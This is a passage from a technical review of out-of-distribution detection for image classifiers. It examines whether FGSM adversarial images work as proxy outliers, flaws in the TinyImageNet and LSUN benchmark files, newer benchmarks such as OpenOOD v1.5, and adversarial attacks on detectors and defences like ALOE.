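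The choice of architecture also had an unexpectedly large effect. Zisselman and Tamar also tested a flow that repeats the linear step in every block, and describe its results as similar to those of the main version. They are similar with real outliers, where the main version detected 84.9% and the alternative 87.1% for house numbers and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. With proxies, however, they detected 48.9% and 86.3%. Because the two versions perform so similarly with real outliers, the gap with proxies is hard to attribute to the density model alone.

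### Channel densities with proxies

Erdil and colleagues tested their channel-wise detector on the two CIFAR ResNets, with four sets of photographs and two kinds of random noise as outliers. They gave adversarial images to every competing method that needs outliers, so no method was given real outliers before testing. Generalized ODIN uses no outliers, and they copied its results from the paper by Hsu and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC for the photographs.

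| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN | Channel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.1% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 91.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.3% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 95.4% |
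| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6% | 87.7% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 75.7% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 98.8% |

Channel densities had the highest AUROC in seven of the eight rows. The exception was again house numbers with CIFAR-100, where the Mahalanobis detector did better. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is demanding because the Mahalanobis detector did much better in this run than in the other two. Channel densities, the Mahalanobis detector and Generalized ODIN all recognised both kinds of noise perfectly, so noise did not separate the leading methods.

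Some of the leads are small enough to depend on arbitrary settings. The densities use a random subset of 5,000 training images, and Erdil and colleagues also tried three other sizes. For house numbers with CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 94.2% with 1,000 images, 94.6% with 2,000, 98.5% with 5,000 and 97.9% with 7,000. With 7,000 images, the detector falls slightly behind the Mahalanobis detector, and its error rate is 17.2% instead of 6.5%. More images helped with TinyImageNet, where the AUROC rose from 98.3% to 98.7%. The lead on CIFAR-100 photographs of objects and scenes, however, persists with all four subset sizes.

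Two other methods in the comparison use outliers to retrain the network itself, and both performed poorly with adversarial images. One fine-tunes the network so that an energy score, computed from all the logits, separates outliers from in-distribution images. With CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, its AUROC was 75.1%, below the softmax score's 77.0%. Its error rate for house numbers with CIFAR-100 was 1.4% with the smallest FGSM step and 92.9% with the largest. The other method, maximum classifier discrepancy, trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers. Its AUROC for house numbers with CIFAR-100 was only 64.9%. Adversarial images may therefore be good enough for weighting existing scores but not for retraining a network.

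### Traces of image processing in the test outliers

Many of the high scores from 2018 to 2020 come from tests on TinyImageNet and LSUN images that Liang and colleagues had cropped or shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Other groups, including Erdil and colleagues, reused these files. According to *CSI* (2020), the shrunken versions contain artificial noise from faulty image operations, which makes them visibly different from CIFAR photographs.

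Shrinking can leave such traces when the software uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes as typical in this field. To shrink an image from 256 to 32 pixels across, this method keeps only one pixel from each 8-by-8 block, so thin lines break up and edges become jagged. Averaging over each block would produce smoother images. A detector can learn to recognise the jagged edges, which raises its benchmark score but doesn't help it recognise unfamiliar objects in a properly resized photograph.

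*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) tests these sets with a baseline that uses no neural network, only a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10. Its average precision, the share of true outliers among the flagged images averaged over different thresholds, was 99.0% for shrunken TinyImageNet images and 99.8% for shrunken LSUN images. When the outliers were a class of CIFAR-10 withheld from training, it was 11.2%, where random guessing would give about 10%. The experiment shows that pixel statistics are enough to separate the shrunken images from CIFAR-10, but it does not prove that faulty resizing is the cause.

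The same result makes it less clear why early layers succeed with TinyImageNet and LSUN. If the local detail they respond to comes from image processing, a regression that weights them heavily will do well on the benchmark and worse elsewhere.

The cropped versions have a different flaw. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that every cropped image has a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake, making it 36 pixels across instead of 32. Removing the frame noticeably changed the results of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. The frame does not affect the 2018 comparison of real outliers and proxies, which used shrunken images, but ODIN's original detection rate of 95.7% for TinyImageNet came from cropped ones.

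To repair the benchmark, *CSI* provides new versions of both sets, each with 10,000 correctly resized images. The ImageNet version also leaves out four classes, including airliners and ambulances, because they overlap with CIFAR-10 classes.

### Outliers that show familiar objects

Overlap of this kind is common. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted the test images by what they show. They removed whole classes that match a CIFAR class, such as the dog breeds in TinyImageNet, and then looked for objects from CIFAR classes in the remaining images. Of the 10,000 TinyImageNet images, 1,207 show something from a CIFAR-10 class and 2,502 show something from a CIFAR-100 class. For the 10,000 LSUN images, the counts are 2 and 2,429.

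These counts limit the share of images a detector should flag if it judges them by their content. Suppose it flags every TinyImageNet image that shows an unfamiliar object and treats the rest like CIFAR photographs, flagging 5% of them. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it would flag 8,793 images with unfamiliar objects and 60 others, or 88.5% of the total. With CIFAR-100, the limit is 76.2% for TinyImageNet and 76.9% for LSUN.

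Lee and colleagues report rates above this limit for almost every such combination. With CIFAR-10, their detector flagged between 94.9% and 97.1% of TinyImageNet images, so it must have flagged many ordinary pictures of dogs and cats. With CIFAR-100, all the results with real outliers exceed the limit, and so do the DenseNet's results with proxies. Only the ResNet's results with proxies, 70.3% and 56.6%, are below it, but that alone does not mean the detector judged images by their content.

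Yang and colleagues then reclassified the familiar images as in-distribution and retested three published detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and TinyImageNet as the outliers.

| Method | Detection rate, original labels | Detection rate, corrected labels | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 99.5% | 45.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy score | 98.4% | 49.4% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
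| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 99.99% | 31.4% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

Relabelling 12% of the outliers as in-distribution can halve the detection rate. The corrected in-distribution set has 11,207 images, so a detector may flag 560 of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose it separates TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 perfectly but cannot distinguish a TinyImageNet dog from a TinyImageNet bottle. It must then accept at least 647 of the 1,207 relabelled images, or 54%. The remaining TinyImageNet images get similar scores, so it accepts about 54% of those too, and the detection rate drops to 46%. This is close to what Yang and colleagues measured for ODIN and the energy score.

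Such a detector would still have an AUROC of about 95%, but the measured values are between 88.8% and 90.4%. The new test set must therefore also be harder in some other way, perhaps because of how its images were prepared.

These problems may make the proxies look better than they are. The traces and the mislabelled images affect TinyImageNet and LSUN, where tuning on proxies instead of real outliers lowered the CIFAR networks' performance by 7.1 percentage points on average. With house numbers as the outliers, the drop was 23.0 points. If TinyImageNet and LSUN are easy because of image processing, the benchmark-wide averages understate how much performance drops without real outliers.

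### Near and far outliers on a newer benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet files because their artefacts make detection trivial. It uses TinyImageNet without the 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR, and it reports near and far outliers separately. For a network trained on one CIFAR dataset, the near outliers are the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet, and the far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, where similarity is harder to judge, the benchmark classes a dataset as near if its images are difficult to detect as outliers.

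*OpenOOD v1.5* tunes methods differently from both conditions of the 2018 test. It chooses each method's settings by AUROC on real validation outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from a collection that also supplies one of the far sets. This is more realistic than tuning on the test outliers' own dataset, but it still provides more help than a builder with only proxies would have.

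The table gives the AUROC of the plain softmax score and of the Mahalanobis score with one layer and with several. The CIFAR results come from ResNet-18 networks and the ImageNet results from a ResNet-50.

| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 84.2% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 89.7% | 73.9% |
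| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 58.7% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 55.4% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 74.3% | 67.5% |

These results reverse the 2018 order. The softmax score, which was the weakest method in 2018, beats both Mahalanobis detectors in every row, and adding layers makes detection worse. On near outliers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the multi-layer detector does no better than chance. Its AUROC of 49.7% for ImageNet is the lowest among the 19 methods that *OpenOOD v1.5* tested there without changing the network. The highest was 78.2%, from ASH, which modifies the activations before scoring and reached 95.7% on far outliers.

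Mahalanobis distances can still be useful on this benchmark. A 2021 variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the mean of all training images. This removes much of the distance that comes from features unusual for any class. The variant reached 89.8% on near outliers for CIFAR-10 and 77.0% for ImageNet, slightly above softmax on both.

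Detectors that are sensitive to image processing also make mistakes on in-distribution images. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a test that counts blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes as in-distribution. With these images included, the AUROC on near outliers falls by more than 10% for most methods, because they tend to flag altered pictures of familiar objects as outliers.

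More recent results leave it unclear how good a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector can be. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, the detector did far better in Krumpl and colleagues' 2026 results than in *OpenOOD v1.5*, though still worse than the softmax score did in *OpenOOD v1.5*. But it came first in Gutbrod and colleagues' 2025 medical benchmark.

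## Why does training on adversarial proxies fail for some outliers?

A regression fitted on adversarial proxies gives weight to the scores that best separate perturbed images from clean ones. If a real outlier lowers other scores instead, the confidence value may hardly change, so the detector can miss the outlier even if those scores are clearly atypical.

### The best weights depend on the outlier

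A simple Gaussian model shows how large this effect can be. Collect the standardised scores of an image in a vector $s$. Suppose that in-distribution scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$. The scores of the proxies have the same covariance but a mean of $-d$, where $d$ lists the average drop in each score. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

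$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(s)}{p_{\mathrm{proxy}}(s)} = d^{\top}C^{-1}s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}C^{-1}d$$

The quadratic terms cancel because the covariances are equal. This leaves a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, which is the form that logistic regression fits. With enough examples and no penalty on large weights, the fitted weights approach

$$w = C^{-1}d$$

Now suppose that a real outlier lowers the scores by $r$ on average instead of $d$, again with the same covariance. The weighted sum falls by $w^{\top}r$ on average, and its variance is $w^{\top}Cw$ in both groups. This gives

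$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}r}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}Cw}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The weights $C^{-1}r$ would maximise the AUROC, but the regression has found $C^{-1}d$.

If the scores are independent and have a variance of 1, the formula becomes $\Phi(|r|\cos\theta/\sqrt{2})$, where $|r|$ is the size of the outlier's shift and $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and $d$. This doesn't depend on the size of the proxies' shift, so in this model a larger FGSM step helps only if it changes how the drop is divided among the scores.

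The table gives an example with two scores, one from an early layer and one from a late layer. The proxies lower only the late score, so the early score gets a weight of zero. Every outlier in the table has a shift of size 3.

| Drop in early score | Drop in late score | Angle | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0° | 98% | 91% |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 45° | 93% | 68% |
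| 2.6 | 1.5 | 60° | 86% | 44% |
| 3 | 0 | 90° | 50% | 5% |

The outlier in the last row is as atypical as the one in the first row, and the early score alone would detect it with an AUROC of 98%. But with the fitted weights, the detector flags it no more often than an in-distribution image.

Equal weights give an AUROC of 93% when either score alone drops by 3, because their direction is 45° from both score axes. That is five percentage points lower than with weights trained on the proxies when the proxies point to the right score, and 43 points higher when they point to the wrong one. Equal weights would still miss an outlier that lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount.

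When scores are correlated, training on proxies can make detection of some outliers worse than chance. In the earlier example, two channels have a correlation of 0.8, and proxies that lower only channel A by 1 lead to weights of 1 for A and −0.8 for B. The AUROC is 88% for outliers that also lower only A by 1, but 17% for outliers that lower only B by 1, because B's weight is negative. Equal weights would give 65% in both cases.

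### Estimating the mismatch in the 2018 benchmark

The results of Lee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the angle. The Gaussian formulas apply to any number of correlated scores once a linear transformation makes them independent with variance 1. The detection rate at 5% false alarms is then $\Phi(|r|\cos\theta - 1.645)$, because the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations below the in-distribution mean.

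Suppose that the weights fitted on real outliers are the best possible, so their angle is zero. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet and house numbers, the detection rate of 91.9% with those weights implies a shift of size 3.04. The rate of 41.9% with FGSM proxies implies that $|r|\cos\theta$ is only 1.44, which corresponds to an angle of 62°. This calculation does not use the measured AUROC, so the AUROC can serve as a check. The table shows the same calculation for the five combinations with the largest losses.

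| Network | Outliers | Implied angle | Predicted AUROC with proxies | Measured AUROC with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | SVHN | 47° | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | SVHN | 41° | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | SVHN | 62° | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | TinyImageNet | 43° | 93.8% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | LSUN | 53° | 90.0% | 82.3% |

For house numbers, the model predicts the AUROC to within half a percentage point in all three cases. For TinyImageNet and LSUN, its predictions are six to eight points too high. The assumption of equal covariance probably fails for these two datasets because the confidence values of outliers vary more than those of in-distribution images.

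These angles summarise the detection rates and don't measure the weights directly. Lee and colleagues also used the proxies to choose the pixel step for test images. A badly chosen step would increase the angle, so some of the loss may come from the step rather than the weights.

### Different outliers need different layers

Weights learned from real outliers vary with the kind of outlier. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, subtract each channel's average over the training images from its average for a test image. They standardise these differences and fit a logistic regression to them. To see which layers matter, they average the absolute regression weights of the channels in each layer of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10.

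Channels in shallow layers could already separate house-number outliers from CIFAR-10 images. The regression relied more on deep layers when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, which makes sense because CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images in colour and texture and differ mainly in the objects they show.

The size of a layer's weight doesn't reliably show how useful the layer is, because channels with the same information can share the weight in many ways. Dong and colleagues therefore also tested detectors that used only the first few layers. The first five layers were enough to reach the best AUROC for house numbers, but adding more layers kept improving it for CIFAR-100. A regression that gives deep layers little weight could thus do very well on house numbers and poorly on CIFAR-100.

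This can be true even though Erdil and colleagues found that single channels detect house numbers better in late layers of a CIFAR-10 network than in early ones. Many weak channels can make a strong detector together. If an outlier lowers the scores of 128 independent channels by 0.3 standard deviations each, one channel gives an AUROC of 58%, but the sum of all 128 gives 99%.

### Which layers does FGSM disturb?

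The answer depends on how researchers measure the disturbance. Steinberg and Munro (*Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) measured how far an attack moves an image's activations at ten points in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They divided each distance by the average distance between two clean images at the same point, to make layers of different sizes comparable. FGSM changed each pixel by at most 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The normalised distance mostly grew with depth under FGSM and two stronger attacks.

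This suggests that late layers react most, but a large displacement doesn't always make an image easy to detect. An attack could move a dog image far from its original position to a place where cat images normally lie, so it would look typical. Steinberg and Munro also counted only attacks that changed the predicted class, which requires a large change near the output. Conversely, a small displacement in an early layer can be easy to detect if it lies along a direction in which training images hardly vary.

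The results differ under other distance measures. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) found that, in image classifiers, the normalised Euclidean distance stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and jumped in the final, fully connected layer. The cosine distance, which depends only on the direction of the activation vector, showed the opposite pattern.

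Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted active features instead of measuring distances. They trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They compared clean images with FGSM images and images from projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack much like BIM. The table gives the average number of active features per image in a ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

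| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

FGSM increased the number of active features by 28% at the first convolution but by only 2% in the last stage, where PGD nearly tripled it. These counts are compatible with the growing distances that Steinberg and Munro found, because an attack can replace many active features without changing the total.

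Neither study measured detection scores, but *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) did. One of the scores it tested was the Mahalanobis score from a single late layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this score had an AUROC of 99.95% on PGD images but only 52.9% on FGSM images, which is close to chance. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 84.2% on PGD and 51.3% on FGSM. The gap was much smaller for CIFAR-10, with 84.5% on PGD and 79.2% on FGSM.

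For the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, a regression fitted on FGSM images of this strength would probably give the late layer little or no weight. If near outliers for these networks are detectable mainly in late layers, as Dong and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, the detector would tend to miss them. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies compares weights fitted on FGSM images with weights fitted on real outliers for the same network.

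The conjecture also doesn't explain the worst result of 2018, when Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on proxies and the CIFAR-100 ResNet lost more on house numbers than on any other outliers. House numbers are far outliers, and early layers detected them well in Dong and colleagues' tests, so weights that favour early layers should have worked. The mismatch may lie between individual early layers, or house numbers may affect a CIFAR-100 network differently from the CIFAR-10 network that Dong and colleagues used.

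### Transfer from one attack to another

The main evidence in favour of FGSM is that weights fitted on it also detect other attacks. Lee and colleagues tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small change to an image that makes the classifier err. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, weights fitted on FGSM detected these images with an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 95.8% for weights fitted on the attack itself. The average drop in AUROC over all six networks was 1.4 percentage points.

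This result is substantial because the two attacks work quite differently. Carlini–Wagner moved the intermediate activations least of the three attacks that Steinberg and Munro tested. The weights also carry over to many real outliers, with small losses in most of the 2018 combinations.

However, transfer between attacks is a poor guide to transfer to real outliers. The table shows how many percentage points AUROC fell when Lee and colleagues fitted their detector on FGSM images instead of the kind of image in the test. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the nearest point at which the predicted class changes. The last column averages three outlier sets.

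| ResNet trained on | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 13.4 |
| SVHN | 23.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |

The three networks' ranking by losses on other attacks is the reverse of their ranking by losses on real outliers. The CIFAR-100 network had the smallest losses on other attacks but by far the largest on real outliers, and the SVHN network showed the opposite pattern. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule, but a builder who tested the CIFAR-100 detector on other attacks would have overestimated how well it detects real outliers.

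A likely reason is that all these attacks start from an in-distribution image and change it slightly to mislead the classifier. An altered photograph of a dog on grass still shows the same dog on the same grass, while a photograph of a house number contains shapes and colours that no dog image contains, perturbed or not. If the weights also work on a second attack, they respond to something the two attacks have in common, which need not involve new content in the image.

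Attacked images also produce different activity in a network's hidden layers than natural images do. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) compared this activity across 400 groups of three CIFAR images: an original, its FGSM copy, and a natural image of the class that the network assigned to the copy. The copy's activity was further from the natural image's than the original's was, even though the network gave the copy and the natural image the same label. Attacked images are therefore unusual enough to serve as negative examples, but real outliers may not be unusual in the same way.

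Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial attacks exploit overlap between a network's features. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly. An attack can then activate many unrelated features a little, and their overlaps add up to a large change in the feature the attacker is targeting. Gorton and Lewis's experiments with small artificial networks support this explanation, but they could not directly control the overlap in a real image classifier. If they are right, adversarial proxies are mostly examples of interference between unrelated features, whereas a new object might activate a few ordinary features in an unusual combination.

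Detectors trained on outliers also seem to transfer poorly to adversarial images. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on PGD images made to fool the classifier. A Mahalanobis detector with weights learned from outliers flagged 7.1% of these images for CIFAR-10 and 4.3% for CIFAR-100, at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is only suggestive, because the attack changed each pixel by at most one brightness step and a stronger attack might have been easier to detect.

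Chen and colleagues argue that the detector is right to accept slightly perturbed images, because the perturbation leaves their content unchanged. If so, training on adversarial proxies labels in-distribution images as outliers. Those labels can still be useful for finding weights, but a detector that learns to reject perturbed images of dogs may not have learned to reject unfamiliar objects.

### A detector for which FGSM proxies worked well

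Adversarial proxies can succeed with a suitable choice of layers. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to distinguish the features of clean objects from those of FGSM-perturbed ones, using features from four layers of an object-detection network. The small network caught 79.9% of unfamiliar objects in OpenImages photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best earlier method on the same ResNet-50 caught 48.7%, although it retrained the whole object-detection network.

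Training on adversarial proxies worked less well for a second outlier set, MS-COCO. The detection rate was about the same as the earlier method's (52.6% versus 52.5%), but the AUROC was lower (80.3% versus 88.7%). Both outlier sets consist of ordinary photographs, so even a modest change of dataset affected how well the same proxies worked.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of layers. Wilson and colleagues selected layers where the network adds an earlier output to a later one and then normalises the activations, because earlier studies suggested that such layers react strongly to unfamiliar inputs. When they trained on the same proxies with 16 other layers chosen at random, the detection rate on OpenImages fell from 79.9% to 33.9%. Using all 60 layers gave 73.3%. Restricting the detector to a few layers before training may prevent it from relying on layers where FGSM and real outliers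 have different effects, but this requires a reason independent of the proxies to expect the chosen layers to work.

### Attacks on the detector itself

The attacks described so far target the classifier. An attacker can also target the detector, by altering an outlier until the detector accepts it or an ordinary image until the detector rejects it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a car's detector accepts an altered mailbox as a familiar object, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In the reverse case, the detector rejects a real stop sign and the car fails to respond correctly.

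Training on FGSM images offers little protection against an attack on the confidence value itself. It produces weights under which one kind of perturbation lowers the confidence value, but the underlying network stays the same, so small pixel changes can still have large effects on the scores. An attacker who knows the network and the weights can compute the gradient of the confidence value and change the pixels in whichever direction raises it.

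Even attacks that target only the classifier often get past detectors. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained network against four such attacks. None gave satisfactory results overall, and only the two based on Mahalanobis distances had partial success, catching some attacks but missing others.

Attacks on the detector do more damage. Chen and colleagues attacked both in-distribution images and outliers, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Each attack took ten steps, following the gradient of the detector's output. The table gives the AUROC for DenseNets, averaged over six outlier sets. Chen and colleagues trained the networks in the last four rows to resist attacks.

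| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| ODIN | 93.9% | 28.5% | 83.6% | 21.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.5% | 32.5% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial training without outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training with unperturbed outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
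| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 98.6% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 66.6% |

Under attack, the three standard detectors did much worse than chance because they rated altered outliers as more typical than altered in-distribution images. The Mahalanobis detector in this test had learned its weights from outliers rather than FGSM images, but the attack follows the gradient of the confidence value, so it would work the same way with either set of weights.

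ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure) is the training method that Chen and colleagues propose. It retrains the whole network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x+\delta)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, $y$ is the correct class, and $\delta$ is the most damaging perturbation within the allowed size. The first term trains the network to classify perturbed training images correctly. The second trains it to assign every class the same probability on perturbed outliers, and $\lambda$ balances the two. A softmax or ODIN score can then detect outliers by their low top probability.

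Both the outliers and their perturbation contribute to the gain. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training without outliers reached an AUROC of 66.7% under attack. Adding unperturbed outliers raised this to 78.4%, and perturbing them raised it to 91.3%. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied web collection, after Chen and colleagues had removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. A builder who has only in-distribution images therefore cannot use ALOE. On the harder CIFAR-100, ALOE with ODIN caught only 11.5% of outliers under attack at a 5% false-alarm rate.

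Larger perturbations overcome this defence as well. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) allowed changes of up to eight brightness steps, which they found leave an image's content unchanged. When they attacked both the CIFAR-10 images and the outliers, the AUROC of ALOE with the softmax score fell from 84.3% to 28.7%. They argue that ALOE works only when its training outliers closely resemble the real ones, a weakness it shares with adversarial proxies.

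Azizmalayeri and colleagues also showed that testing a detector by attacking the classifier overstates the detector's security. The defence from *Open-set Adversarial Defense* had an AUROC of 81.3% when they attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the detector. Their own method trains a separate network to recognise outliers, using artificial features from a generator and real photographs of food. When they attacked both inliers and outliers, its AUROC was 69.3% for CIFAR-10 and 55.3% for CIFAR-100.

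## Do other kinds of proxy outliers work better?

Several other kinds of proxy outlier have produced very good detectors, but few experiments change only the proxies. Many methods also retrain the network on their proxies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the proxies from that of the extra training. The closest comparison with the adversarial recipe is the work of Dong and colleagues, who leave the network unchanged and learn only how to combine its channels.

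### Shuffled images and a fixed network

For each channel, the detector of Dong and colleagues subtracts the average over the training images from the average for the test image. Many networks already store an estimate of the training averages for batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel. A small classifier then combines the differences from all channels, using either logistic regression, with about 8,000 weights for a ResNet-34, or a three-layer neural network.

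This difference has a sign, unlike a density or a Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a channel averages 0.8 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Images with averages of 1.1 and 0.5 are both three standard deviations away, so a density that is symmetric around 0.8 would give them the same score. In a logistic regression on the differences, one image raises the confidence value by as much as the other lowers it. The proxies therefore have to move each channel in the same direction as real outliers. A three-layer network can learn to flag shifts in both directions, but only if the proxies include both.

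Dong and colleagues make proxies by cutting each CIFAR-10 image into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rearranging the blocks at random. This keeps the colours and the detail within each block but breaks up the object. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer produces the same output as before at 36 of the 64 positions in a block, because at those positions it covers only pixels from that block. Moving these outputs does not change the channel's average. Filters in deeper layers cover larger areas, so more of their output changes.

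The table gives detection rates at 5% false alarms for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The middle column gives the results when the detector learned from real CIFAR-100 images instead of shuffled ones. The last column gives the best result for each row from four methods that use no outliers.

| Outliers | Shuffled proxies | CIFAR-100 as proxies | Best method without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.7% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
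| Textures | 94.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.9% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet, cropped | 96.1% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| iSUN | 99.7% | – | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | – | 57.4% |

Shuffled images worked about as well as real photographs from another dataset, averaging 95.4% over the four shared outlier sets, compared with 94.4% for the photographs. The cropped images may be easier to detect than they should be because of their black frames, but the results for house numbers and textures do not have this problem. Shuffling did at least as well as the best method without outliers in all but one row, although its lead was large only for textures and CIFAR-100.

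Detection with shuffled proxies is still weakest for near outliers. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 90.1% with shuffled proxies and 95.4% when the detector learned from real CIFAR-100 images. Shuffling an image of a dog leaves no recognisable object, so the proxies help little in distinguishing the intact but unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100 from familiar ones.

Real CIFAR-100 images were also useful proxies for other kinds of network. Dong and colleagues used them with five networks, including a vision transformer and a ResNet trained without class labels, and tested each network on the four unseen outlier sets. Detection rates ranged from 89.0% to 99.9% across the 20 combinations. The proxies were near outliers and the test sets were mostly far outliers, which is probably easier than the reverse.

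Very few real outliers can also be enough. With 25 in-distribution images and 25 outliers of the kind in the test, the detector had a higher AUROC than ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, a detector based on Gram matrices and the energy score. The three-layer network overfitted slightly, so Dong and colleagues recommend logistic regression for such small samples. With 50 examples and 8,000 weights, the fit depends largely on the penalty on large weights. The result suggests that so few outliers are often enough, provided they are of the right kind.

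### Other ways of altering training images

Each way of altering an image keeps some of its properties and destroys others, which affects what a detector can learn from it.

| Proxy | Kept from the training image | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM copy | Object, layout, overall colours | Fine detail |
| Shuffled blocks | Colours, detail within blocks | Shape of the object |
| Shuffled pixels | Colours | Shape and all local detail |
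| Average of two images | Faint outlines of both objects | Contrast, identity of the object |
| Inverted colours | Shapes and outlines | Colours |

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses a mixture of such images as validation data. The mixture includes pixel-by-pixel averages of two training images, puzzles made of 16 rearranged patches, images with altered colour channels, images with speckle noise, and pure noise.

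Mixing different kinds of proxies can protect against a bad choice. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose half the proxies lower the early score and the other half lower the late score by the same amount. The regression then gives both scores equal weight, and the AUROC is 93% for either kind of outlier. With only one kind of proxy, it is 98% for that kind of outlier and 50% for the other.

An alteration can also be too mild. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023), which makes outliers by corrupting training images, points out that a corrupted image is still in-distribution if its meaning survives. Training a network to be uncertain about such images would work against its main task. By this standard, a weak FGSM copy is a poor outlier for retraining a network, even if it can still help weight fixed scores.

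### Images generated near the class boundaries

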